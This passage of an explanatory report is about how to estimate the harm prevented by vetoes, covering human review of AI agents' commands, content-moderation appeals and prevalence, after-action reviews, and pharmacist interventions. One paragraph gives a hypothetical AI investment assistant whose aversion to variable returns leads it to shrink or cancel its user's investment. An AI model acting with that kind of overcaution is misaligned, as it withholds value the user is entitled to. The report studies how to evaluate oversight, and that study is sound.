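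### Choosing what to compare a veto with

Every estimate of prevented harm compares what happened with some alternative. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the alternative explicit. In their definition, an action harms someone to the extent that the person would have been better off under a chosen default action. If U is how well off the person is, then

harm = average of max(0, U under the default − U under the action)

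benefit = average of max(0, U under the action − U under the default)

Subtracting an action's harm from its benefit gives its average effect. Measuring the two separately can distinguish actions that have the same average effect. Suppose half the patients with a disease die without treatment. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a harsh drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, the mild drug harms nobody, but the harsh drug harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without it.

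Richens and colleagues suggest that the default should depend on the question. Researchers testing whether a drug is harmful might compare it with a placebo, while a court deciding whether a doctor was negligent might compare the doctor's decision with standard practice.

The choice also changes how much credit an overseer gets. The skilled overseer in the five-overseer example prevented 15 harms, missed 5, wrongly vetoed 35 harmless actions and correctly approved 945. The table counts a wrong veto as a loss of 1 and a missed harm as a loss of 50. In the last row, an automated check would have blocked 12 of the same harmful actions and 20 of the same harmless ones, and nothing else.

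| What would have happened without the overseer | Benefit | Harm | Net credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action goes ahead | 750 | 35 | 715 |
| No action goes ahead | 945 | 250 | 695 |
| The automated check decides | 150 | 15 | 135 |

The overseer made the same decisions in all three rows, but the credit depends on what would have happened otherwise. If every action would have gone ahead, all the credit comes from vetoes, and the 5 missed harms count only as benefits the overseer failed to provide. If nothing would have gone ahead, vetoes earn no credit, and the overseer gets credit for allowing useful work and blame for the harms that followed from approvals.

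An employer deciding whether to keep a reviewer's post should use whatever would realistically replace it as the default. For example, if a company removed the reviewer who must approve a coding agent's commands before they run, it would probably switch off the approval prompts or rely on an automated check rather than leave every request unanswered. A fairer default for judging the person in the post is what a typical colleague would have decided with the same information.

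Another example from Richens and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a decision-maker takes responsibility for every loss. Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, but the return varies widely. Her AI assistant can make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens. An assistant designed to avoid variable returns never makes this trade. If its aversion is strong enough, it shrinks or cancels the investment, because its objective does not distinguish market losses from losses the assistant caused. An assistant that avoids only the losses it causes, compared with leaving the investment alone, never reduces Alice's expected return. Overseers blamed for every accident, even those they could not have foreseen, may likewise cancel useful work to protect themselves.

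### When a later safeguard would have caught it

A veto may stop a harmful action that something else would have stopped anyway. At Duane Arnold, the later safeguard was a set of portable generators and pumps known as FLEX equipment. Operators decided not to move it into position after the storm, and they never needed it. If the plant had not had this equipment, Hunter's estimate of the probability of core damage would have been 7.8 in 1,000, about ten times as high. Because the equipment was available, a failure of the diesel generators would have been less likely to damage the core, so the diesel generators deserve less credit.

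Suppose an overseer blocks a command that has a 3% chance of deleting a database, and the team could restore the data from a backup nine times out of ten. The veto prevents an expected 0.003 permanent losses, compared with 0.03 without a backup. The overseer should still get full credit for preventing the interruption, because restoring a database takes time.

Credit is harder to divide when two people review the same actions. Suppose 100 harmful proposals go to an early reviewer, who passes on whatever they approve to a late reviewer. Each catches 90% of harmful proposals, and their mistakes are unrelated. The early reviewer blocks 90 and the late reviewer blocks 9 of the remaining 10, so together they prevent 99 harms.

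If the employer removed either reviewer, 10 harmful proposals would get through instead of 1. By this measure, each reviewer prevents only 9 harms, for a total of 18. The other 81 prevented harms are missing from the total because either reviewer alone would have stopped them. An employer who judged both posts nearly worthless and abolished them would let all 100 proposals through.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit for all 99 prevented harms between the two reviewers. It averages what each reviewer adds when working alone (90) and when joining the other (9), so each gets credit for 49.5. This is a sensible way to share a bonus. But 9 is the right figure for deciding whether to cut one of the posts, and the catch rate of 90% is the right one for judging either reviewer's skill.

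The difference can be large. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, human review would get credit for preventing 143 harms if the automated check was not going to run, but only 6 if it was.

A later safeguard often fails for the same reasons as an earlier one, which makes the earlier one more valuable. Two reviewers who rely on the same misleading summary from an agent will tend to miss the same harmful commands. The late reviewer may also read less carefully because somebody has already approved the request. To find out what the late reviewer would have caught, an employer could send them some of the requests the early reviewer vetoed, without disclosing the vetoes, and make sure that none of the actions runs whatever the late reviewer decides.

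### Replaying an AI agent's commands

Waymo could rerun its own software but had to model other people's behaviour. The same distinction applies to AI agents. An employer can run a blocked command in a copy of the computer system to see what harm it would have caused through its effects on that system. If the harm depends on how people would have responded, the replay shows only part of it.

| Blocked command | What a replay can show | What depends on people |
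|---|---|---|
| Delete unused cloud systems | Which systems disappear | How much the outage would have cost customers |
| Change the structure of a database | Whether data vanish or programs crash | How users would have coped with the fault |
| Install an unfamiliar software package | Which files it changes and which servers it tries to contact | What an attacker would have done with access |
| Email a file to a customer | Whether the file contains confidential data | Whether the customer would have passed it on |
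| Pay an invoice | Whether the details match the company's records | Whether the recipient is a thief |

The Terraform clean-up would have been a good candidate for a replay. But the copy would need to include the laptop's faulty configuration, so a log of only the rejected command's text would not be enough. The employer would have to save the relevant files, settings and permissions at the moment of the veto, because they may change within minutes.

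The copy must also have no connection to the real system. Otherwise the replay could delete the data the overseer protected, or a malicious package could escape from the copy. Cutting all connections makes the replay less realistic, because many programs need to contact other services. Engineers can write stand-ins for those services, but a stand-in that always replies correctly may hide a failure the real service would have caused.

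Whether some commands cause harm depends on what the agent does next. An agent that has just deleted a folder might notice the mistake and restore it, or go on to delete the backup. The employer could restart the agent from the saved point and let it continue in the copy. Language models can respond differently to the same situation, so the employer would need to do this many times. If the agent destroyed the data in 12 of 40 runs, the veto would count as preventing about 0.3 of a loss. This would avoid the weakness of Waymo's single predictions, if the employer used the same version of the model.

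Replays can include commands that are too dangerous for random release, because only a copy is at risk. As with random release, the employer should randomly choose which vetoes to replay. If it can replay deletions but not emails or payments, the result applies only to deletions, and an overseer who is excellent at spotting fraudulent invoices gets no credit for that skill.

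## Appeals and second looks in content moderation

Removing a post is a kind of veto, although it often comes after some users have seen the post. The platform can keep a copy, so another person can check the moderator's decision by looking at the post and deciding again. Nobody has to simulate the post or release it at random to make this check.

The second reviewer can tell whether the post broke a rule, but not whether it would have hurt anyone. A threat breaks the rules even if its target would never have seen it, and a permitted joke can start a campaign of harassment. Platforms therefore call a removal wrong if the post broke no rule. Estimating harm takes other evidence, such as experts' ratings of how much damage a post was likely to do.

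### What a reversal rate leaves open

Suppose moderators remove 1,000 posts, users appeal 100 of the removals, and the platform reverses 40, a reversal rate of 40%. If every appeal decision is correct, 40 removals were wrong and 60 were right, but nobody has rechecked the other 900. The share of all removals that were wrong could be anywhere from 4%, if those 900 were all right, to 94%, if they were all wrong.

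The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users contest moderation decisions. In the law's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% across 45.3 million complaints for the second half of 2025 (*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*). The rate was 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

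We can infer little about moderation as a whole from these rates. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in that half-year and reversed 46.2% of the decisions. According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), TikTok also reported taking 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative. If every complaint concerned one of those actions, users contested 6% of them, and the share of wrong actions could be from 2.8% to 97%.

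TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation, meaning 2.4% of automated actions were wrong. The reversals alone exceed that share. The figures may cover different decisions, or appeals staff may restore some posts that did break a rule. Trujillo and colleagues recommend caution with all such data, partly because TikTok's entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions include only 169 million automated actions.

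### Who appeals

Users probably appeal more often when they think the platform made a mistake, so the 900 uncontested removals in the example are likely to include a smaller share of errors than the 100 contested ones. But many people whose posts broke no rule don't appeal, because they expect to lose or don't care enough about the post. Others appeal with no case. In the second half of 2025, YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", according to Maynard.

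Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, allows appeals except in cases of "extreme safety concerns", according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Appeals therefore reveal nothing about mistakes in those cases, although Meta also restores some posts without an appeal when it finds its own errors.

The cost of appealing also changes who appeals. Before the Digital Services Act became law, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested external dispute resolution in a laboratory game. Users paid a fee to complain, and if they won, the platform refunded it and paid for the review. Platforms' decisions became more accurate. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that the final law allows only a small fee and that all eleven certified dispute bodies now charge users nothing. They argue that free disputes encourage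 quantity over quality, writing from experience with an industry partnership whose members pay for these disputes even when they win.

An appeal fee could change the reversal rate even if moderators removed exactly the same posts. Suppose the fee deterred 60 of the 100 appeals in the example, and only 5 of those would have succeeded. The platform would reverse its decision in 35 of the remaining 40, and its reversal rate would rise from 40% to 88%.

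Easier procedures could have the opposite effect. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made binding Meta's commitments to simplify reporting and appeals within four months. Users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the form for reporting illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). If more people with weak cases complain as a result of the changes, Meta's reversal rate may fall even if its moderators are no more accurate.

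Users can also complain that a platform left a post up, which helps to reveal missed violations. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested this by reporting 301 items it considered illegal on five platforms and filing 134 internal complaints (*Rights Without Reach*, 2025). The success rate of its complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025, according to Arimont's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026). These rates are far below the 39.1% for all complaints, but HateAid chose its cases for a different purpose and mostly asked platforms to remove posts rather than restore them.

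### Decisions by outside bodies

A platform that reviews its own decisions may be reluctant to admit mistakes. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding. Few users do this. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided.

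Most of those rulings may not reflect a judgement about the post. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest dispute bodies, reports 10,285 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 (72%), the platform did not supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. It overturned 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 platform decisions it could review. Including the default rulings would raise the overturn rate to 88%.

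The 59% also varies with the type of dispute. The centre overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed, 63% of decisions to leave a post up, and 35% of account suspensions. It reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions because platforms rarely supplied the content, and the ones it saw may not be typical.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. But Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that in disputes over restricted content where User Rights needed to see the post, 66% of its decisions were based on missing information. Where it carried out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time. Two of these researchers work for User Rights. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, commissioned by the European Commission, lists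 the exchange of case information as one of five problem areas.

Even a full review covers only the cases that people bring. The centre overturned 70% of about 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and Euronews (2026) described the platforms as "systematically failing" to enforce their own policies. The figure supports only the narrower conclusion that, when the centre could see the post, it usually agreed with people who objected strongly enough to bring it a hate speech decision. The platforms may have handled most other reports correctly.

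### Re-reviewing a random sample

A platform can fill the gap that appeals leave by checking removals that nobody contested:

1. Draw a random sample of the uncontested removals.
2. Mix in posts that moderators left up, so that reviewers cannot assume that every post was a removal.
3. Hide the original decision and ask new reviewers to apply the same rules.
4. Calculate the share of sampled removals that the new reviewers would have left up, and apply it to all the uncontested ones.

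In the example, suppose new reviewers check 100 of the 900 uncontested removals and find 5 wrong. That suggests 45 mistakes among the 900, or 85 in total with the 40 successful appeals. The estimated share of wrong removals is therefore 8.5%, with a range of about 6% to 14% after allowing for sampling error. The range from appeals alone was 4% to 94%.

Meta began publishing a similar figure in 2025. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label samples of the content it acted on and estimate the share that broke a rule. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one removal in 11 on Facebook was therefore wrong. Meta does not say whether its labellers know that every post in the sample had already been acted on. If they do, they may tend to agree with the original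 decision.

The new reviewers also make mistakes, and when most removals are right, random mistakes make moderators look worse than they are. Suppose 10% of removals were wrong, and a reviewer misjudges 5% of the posts that broke a rule and 5% of those that didn't. The reviewer will correctly identify most of the wrong removals (9.5% of the sample) but will also mark some correct removals as wrong (4.5%), and so will report that 14% were wrong.

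Meta sometimes has two people label a post and asks a third to settle any disagreement. If the labelers' mistakes are unrelated, this would reduce the reported figure in the example to 10.6%, close to the true 10%.

A third opinion doesn't help if the rule is unclear. Suppose 20% of the removed posts are so ambiguous that any reviewer is equally likely to remove them or leave them up, and everyone agrees that the rest broke a rule. New reviewers will disagree with half of the ambiguous removals, so 10% of all removals will look wrong, however many people vote. But two new reviewers who judged the posts separately would also disagree with each other about 10% of them, so the moderator did no worse than the reviewers. A platform should therefore compare how often reviewers disagree with the moderator with how often they disagree among themselves.

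### Prevalence

Reviewing removals can't show how many violating posts the moderators missed. For that, platforms estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break a rule:

prevalence = views of violating posts / views of all posts

Staff sample views at random and check whether each viewed post broke a rule. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares this to testing the air for pollutants. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one view.

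Counting views can give a very different result from counting posts. Suppose users publish 100 violating posts. If left up, 99 of them would get 100 views each and one would get 100,000. Moderators who remove only the 99, before anyone sees them, catch 99% of the posts but prevent only 9% of the views.

Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) describes prevalence as the violating content that people see "because we missed it". Prevalence also includes posts that people saw before moderators removed them. High prevalence may therefore result from slow decisions as well as wrong ones.

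Violations are rare, so the samples must be large. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about 10, and the estimate could easily be from 0.04% to 0.16%. Reducing the margin of error to 0.01 percentage points requires a sample of about 384,000 views.

Pinterest gets more information from each label by sampling suspicious posts more often. An automated system gives every post a risk score, and posts with higher scores or more views are more likely to be selected. Pinterest corrects for these unequal chances with the kind of weighting that Stripe uses for released payments. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that this sampling method raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. A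 language model labels the posts, and people check some of its labels. Prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so report counts would be a poor measure of what users see.

Small labelling errors can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the labeller recognises 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1 harmless post in 1,000. The measured prevalence will be about 0.19%, nearly twice the true value. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

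true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of violating posts the labeller recognises, and f is the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags. With r at 90% and f at 0.1%, the correction recovers the true 0.1%. But f must be known very precisely, because an error of 0.05 percentage points in it would change the estimate by about half. Pinterest prefers to publish the uncorrected figure and monitor the labeller's error rates separately.

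Prevalence also depends on what people post. If a war breaks out and users share more violent videos, prevalence can rise even though moderators catch the same proportion. A platform that removed everything would have the lowest prevalence, just as it would have the lowest count of missed harms.

A platform can estimate its moderators' catch rate by re-reviewing removals and checking a random sample of posts, rather than views. In the example, about 915 of the 1,000 removals were right. Suppose a million other posts stayed up, and a sample of 100,000 contains 80 that broke a rule. That suggests the moderators missed 800 violations and caught 915 of 1,715, or 53%. They removed fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the permitted posts, which gives a d′ of about 3.8. Few other employers can calculate this for real decisions without releasing anything they have blocked.

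Platforms now report similar figures for their automated systems in the EU. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a catch rate of 52%, according to Trujillo and colleagues. It also reported an accuracy of 100%, presumably after rounding. If 1 post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a system with that precision and catch rate judges about 99.95% of posts correctly, even though it misses nearly half of the violations. YouTube reported a catch rate of 0.15% for users' content, while X reported nearly 99%. Differences this large suggest that the companies measured different things.

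### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would relax its moderation to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), automated systems would focus on illegal content and serious violations, while Meta would rely more on user reports for less serious ones. Meta also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required more confidence before removing content, and sometimes required several layers of review. In signal detection terms, it raised its threshold and tried to improve its sensitivity.

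The table shows what Meta has reported since then about mistakes and about one kind of violation on Facebook.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Share of Facebook views that went to prohibited violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10% to 20% (December) | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes halved | About 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
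| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Little change, apart from a brief software fault | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

By the middle of 2025, Meta had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, also fell by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, so the drop in mistakes doesn't prove that decisions became more accurate. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals, 150 of them wrong, and then cancels 500 of the 1,000 at random. Its mistakes fall from 150 to 75, but 15% of its remaining removals are still wrong, and it now leaves up 425 posts it was right to remove.

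Precision is a better test because it measures mistakes as a share of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts mistakes worldwide at about one removal in ten, the lower end of the estimate for December 2024. The error rate may therefore have halved or hardly changed, and the two estimates may cover different sets of removals.

Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook, whose share of views roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026. Meta attributed the first increase partly to more sharing of such content and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. It attributed the increases in the third quarter of 2025 largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples, and the latest one to real-world events.

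Labelling changes make it hard to compare prevalence between periods. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase" in late 2025 because of new training and procedures for reviewers. It also says that Meta will start using AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. Meta could separate real changes from labelling changes by having the same reviewers label old and new samples together.

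Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* accused Meta of presenting the first results of its policy changes as a victory, even though violent content, bullying and harassment had all increased while removals fell. The increase in bullying and harassment was small, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Before any results appeared, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) had warned that Meta might stop enforcing its rules in 97% of key areas. Meta's figures don't suggest a collapse on that scale, but Meta collected and labelled the data itself. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the aim of fewer mistakes in theory, but doubted that a company with Meta's record would pursue it carefully and sincerely.

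Meta also loosened its rules on hate speech in January 2025, which weakens the comparison further. Posts that the new rules permit no longer count towards prevalence. Users could therefore see much more of what the old rules prohibited while the official figure stayed the same. Labelling a sample from each period under both sets of rules would show how much of the apparent stability came from the rule change.

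A before-and-after comparison also cannot show what would have happened if Meta had kept its old thresholds. A platform could find out by applying the old thresholds to posts from a randomly chosen group of users and the new ones to everyone else's. It would then re-review removals and sample views of posts from both groups over the same months. Wars, elections and new labelling methods would affect both sets of figures alike, so the difference between them would show how many extra violating views the platform had accepted for each wrong removal it avoided.

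## After-action reviews and expert panels

A second content moderator can check a removed post against a written rule, but many other overseers have no such rule. They refuse a command or question a prescription because it looks too dangerous, and a reviewer has to judge how dangerous it was. Employers could adapt the methods that armies and hospitals have developed for reviewing past decisions.

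### How the US Army reviews an exercise

An after-action review is a structured discussion in which an event's participants work out what happened and how to do better next time. US Army researchers introduced the method in training exercises in the mid-1970s, according to *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999). Before then, umpires decided whether a mock assault had succeeded by weighing factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. The senior umpire later lectured the soldiers on their mistakes, and many resented criticism based on opinion.

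New equipment gave the Army a more objective record. In an early version from 1973, soldiers wore numbered helmets and carried rifles with telescopes. A soldier who fired a blank reported the target's number, and a controller declared that person a casualty. Lasers and sensors later replaced the telescopes. The National Training Center, which held its first battles between opposing forces in 1982, made after-action reviews its main form of feedback. The method spread slowly, as Garvin (2000) notes in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, but it was standard Army procedure by 2000.

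The U.S. Army's *After Action Reviews and Reports* lists the questions for participants:

1. What should have happened?
2. What did happen?
3. Why did it happen?
4. How can we repeat the successes and correct the failures?

The leader of an after-action review gets everyone to agree on the facts before they discuss causes. In a fictional example from Morrison and Meliza, the enemy destroys a platoon as it crosses open ground. The company first establishes that another platoon should have provided covering fire, then that this platoon reached its position late. The company can then look for better ways to coordinate movement with covering fire.

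Participants often can't establish such facts from memory. A table of rounds fired can show at a glance that only two of a platoon's four tanks used their guns. Discovering this from a replay might take 15 minutes. Soldiers who played the enemy may also join the discussion, because they know things the unit could not see, including how many casualties it inflicted.

### What the studies of debriefs measured

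After-action reviews, also called debriefs, seem to improve later performance. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies. On average, people and teams who held debriefs performed 0.67 standard deviations better than those in comparison conditions, or 0.54 better when three unusually large results were excluded. A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur found an effect of 0.79, according to Muñoz (2022).

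Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result as a 25% improvement. This means a move from the 50th to the 75th percentile of the comparison group, not a 25% increase in the work people got done. The effect is still large for discussions that averaged 18 minutes, although many of the studies did not assign participants at random.

This evidence doesn't show that debriefs judge past decisions accurately. The meta-analysis measured how well people performed afterwards, and a team might improve even if it had misunderstood its earlier mistake. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also excluded reviews whose main purpose was to evaluate staff. In 40 of the 46 samples, participants worked on simulated tasks, where it is usually easier to establish what happened than in ordinary work.

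### Reviewing an event that did not happen

The Army's questions work well for an approval that led to an accident, but not for a veto. The table applies them to the Terraform clean-up, first as it happened and then as if a colleague had refused the command.

| Question | Clean-up went ahead | Colleague refused |
|---|---|---|
| What should have happened? | The agent removes duplicate systems | The agent removes duplicate systems |
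| What did happen? | The command wiped the live systems | Nothing |
| Why? | The new laptop had the wrong configuration | The colleague thought the command looked dangerous |
| What should change? | Check the configuration before deleting anything | Unclear |

If a refusal prevented an outage, its only visible result would be a delay. After an exercise, the Army can ask the soldiers who played the enemy what the unit failed to see, but reviewers of the refusal would have no one to ask about an outage that never occurred.

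The review can still ask whether blocking was the right response to what the colleague knew. An employer could answer that question as follows:

1. At the moment of each decision, save everything the overseer could see, such as the command, the agent's explanation and the relevant settings. Do this for approvals as well as vetoes.
2. Remove anything that came later, including accidents, complaints and repairs.
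3. Draw a random sample of vetoes and another of approvals, and shuffle them together.
4. Give the cases to reviewers who had no part in them. Each reviewer works alone and writes down the probability that the action would cause harm, without knowing what the overseer decided.
5. Take the median of the reviewers' probabilities, reveal the overseer's decision, and compare it with the best threshold for blocking.

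Hiding later events from reviewers protects them from hindsight and outcome bias, and including approvals among the cases stops them from assuming that the overseer blocked every action. Reviewers should also know roughly how common harm is in the overseer's ordinary work. Otherwise, if half the cases they see are vetoes, they may think harm is more common than it is.

Suppose the best threshold for blocking a command is a 2% chance of harm, and three reviewers estimate the chance for one command at 1%, 3% and 8%. The median estimate is 3%, so the overseer should have blocked the command, whatever happened afterwards.

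The saved file may omit something the overseer knew, such as a warning from a colleague, so the employer can add a second round in which the reviewers read the overseer's written reason and may revise their estimates. Keeping both estimates would show how much the verdict depends on the overseer's account, which a persuasive writer could exaggerate.

Some accidents are too well known to hide from reviewers. Anyone who had read about the Terraform accident would recognise the command, so the employer would have to leave the case out or find reviewers who had not heard of it.

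### Checking the panel against real outcomes

A panel's probabilities are opinions, but an employer can test them on approved actions, whose outcomes are known. If the panel gives 2,000 approved actions an average 0.5% probability of harm, about 10 should cause harm. If 25 do, the panel underestimates the danger.

This test would take three reviewers a total of 500 hours if each spent five minutes on every case. The employer could save most of that time by choosing approvals that looked risky. If 200 of these had an average 5% probability of harm, the panel would again expect 10 harms but would need only 50 hours. Risky approvals are also more like the actions that overseers block.

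A panel that passes the test may still misjudge vetoes. The overseer may have approved risky-looking actions only after learning something reassuring that the file omits. The blocked actions would then be more dangerous than the approved ones that the panel rated equally risky. Replaying some blocked commands in a copy of the system would help reveal this error.

### Putting a price on pharmacists' interventions

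Hospital pharmacists check prescriptions and recommend changes to the doctors who wrote them. For more than twenty years, researchers have estimated the value of these recommendations by rating how likely each patient was to suffer harm without the change. Nesbit (2001), in *Implementation and pharmacoeconomic analysis of a clinical staff pharmacist practice model*, estimated that 4,959 interventions over 12 months avoided $488,436 in costs from adverse drug events (harms connected with medicines).

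*Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital* (Gallagher, Byrne and colleagues, 2014) applied Nesbit's method to 4,257 interventions made in 2012 at a hospital site in Cork, Ireland. The table gives the paper's examples and results. Multiplying the number of interventions by the rated chance of harm gives the expected number of harms.

| Rated chance of harm | Example | Interventions | Expected harms |
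|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pharmacist suggests a cheaper drug purely to save money | 840 | 0 |
| 1% | Chart omits a bisphosphonate, a bone drug the patient regularly takes | 683 | 6.8 |
| 10% | Patient takes an antibiotic twice a day instead of three times | 1,514 | 151.4 |
| 40% | Doctor has not reduced a diabetes drug for a patient with poor kidney function | 1,101 | 440.4 |
| 60% | Doctor adds the heart drug amiodarone without reducing the patient's digoxin | 119 | 71.4 |

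The expected harms add up to 670. Gallagher and colleagues took the cost of an adverse drug event from a German study and put it at €1,057, which gives

avoided cost = 670 × €1,057 ≈ €708,000

They estimated that the interventions cost €81,942 in pharmacists' time, so the hospital avoided €8.64 in costs for each euro it spent.

Most of these interventions were not strictly vetoes. The doctor made the final decision, and 1,820 of the interventions pointed out a drug missing from the patient's chart. But once the doctor changes the prescription, the evaluator cannot observe what would have happened without the change, just as with a veto.

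The method gives partial credit for preventing a possible harm, as the nuclear regulator's calculations do, but its scale is too coarse for many overseers because it has no rating between 1% and 10%. If the best threshold for a veto is 2%, a reviewer who thinks an action has a 3% chance of causing harm must choose either 1%, which makes the veto look wrong, or 10%, which more than triples the veto's value.

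### How much the raters agree

One researcher rated every intervention in the Cork study, and two academic pharmacists independently rated a random sample of 100. Average agreement among the three was 0.744, which Gallagher and colleagues considered acceptable. This suggests that similar experts would have given similar ratings, but it doesn't show that 40% of the patients in the 40% group would have come to harm, since experts with the same training may share mistaken beliefs.

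Raters agreed much less in a study at another Irish hospital. Ronan, Shannon and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in an Irish University Teaching Hospital*, asked three clinical pharmacists, an academic pharmacist and a general practitioner to rate 113 interventions on the same scale. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.003 to 0.623, where 0 means raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree.

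Ronan and colleagues used the median rating for each intervention and found that 66.4% had a medium or high chance of preventing harm (40% or 60% on the scale), compared with 28.7% in the earlier study. The avoided cost was €375 per intervention, compared with €166, although the two studies used nearly the same cost for an adverse drug event. The patients and the pharmacists' work may have differed, but the raters may also have had different ideas of what a medium risk was.

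The hospital could have checked whether the ratings were plausible. The ratings imply that pharmacists prevented about 39 harms by reviewing 128 patients. An estimated 1,135 patients stayed on the same wards during the study. If the other 1,007 were similar, they should have suffered about 300 harms that a pharmacist's review would have prevented. A search of their medical records could show whether the true number was close to that.

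Recommendations that doctors reject offer another check, because the patient continues with the original prescription. The Cork study recorded 61 such rejections. At the average rating of about 16%, roughly ten of those patients would have come to harm. The true number might be lower even if the ratings were accurate overall, because doctors probably reject the less important recommendations.

In both studies, the raters saw only cases in which a pharmacist had intervened. Adding prescriptions that pharmacists had passed without comment, without telling the raters which were which, would show whether they could distinguish the two groups. If they gave both groups the same average probability of harm, either the pharmacists had chosen poorly when to intervene or the raters could not recognise a dangerous prescription.

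### Why the savings are often too high

Many studies do not estimate the probability of harm. *Methods used to attribute costs avoided from pharmacist interventions in acute care* (2021) reviewed 39 studies and found that only 18 mentioned assigning a probability. The rest in effect treated harm as certain, and the review concluded that published savings were "likely to be inflated". In the Cork study, assuming that harm was certain for all 3,417 interventions with any rated risk would have raised the avoided cost from €708,000 to €3.6 million.

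Even when researchers estimate the probability of harm, a single judgement can account for most of the total. In Cork, the group given a 40% risk accounts for two-thirds of the expected harms. If the true risk in that group was 20%, the avoided cost would fall by a third.

A recommendation prevents harm only if the doctor follows it. In Cork, doctors were known to have accepted only about 30% of the recommendations, and for most of the rest nobody recorded the outcome. Counting only the known acceptances reduces the return from €8.64 to €2.59 per euro. Some later studies avoid this uncertainty. For example, *Evaluating the economic impact of clinical pharmacist interventions*, which covers women's health care in Qatar, leaves out interventions that a physician did not approve.

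The cost of a harm is also uncertain. *Financial impact of medication reviews by clinical pharmacists* puts the saving from detecting one drug interaction at €725, but cites other estimates from €285 to €14,943. *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* assigns Nesbit's probabilities to categories from a standard index that grades medication errors by severity. This can overstate the value of preventing a grave but very unlikely harm.

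The return also depends on how much of the overseer's time the researchers count. Gallagher and colleagues counted 22.5 minutes for each intervention. They mention two American studies that counted pharmacists' whole salaries and found returns of only 3.1 and 1.2. An employer assessing a reviewer of AI agents should likewise count the time spent reading commands that the reviewer approved, because the reviewer could not have found the dangerous ones without reading the rest.

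Finally, the lowest possible rating is zero. A pointless recommendation counts against a pharmacist only for the time it took, even if the patient goes without a useful drug. Adding up these ratings would therefore favour a pharmacist who questioned every prescription. Patanwala, Narayan and colleagues have since published advice on such studies in *Proposed guidance on cost-avoidance studies in pharmacy practice*.

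### Answering for the process or the outcome

Employers can hold overseers accountable for outcomes, by asking them to explain what went wrong, or for process, by asking how they reached their decisions, whatever happened next. Only process accountability can treat vetoes and approvals alike, because a veto has no outcome to explain. Outcome accountability also encourages overseers to block more, since they seldom have to answer for wrong vetoes.

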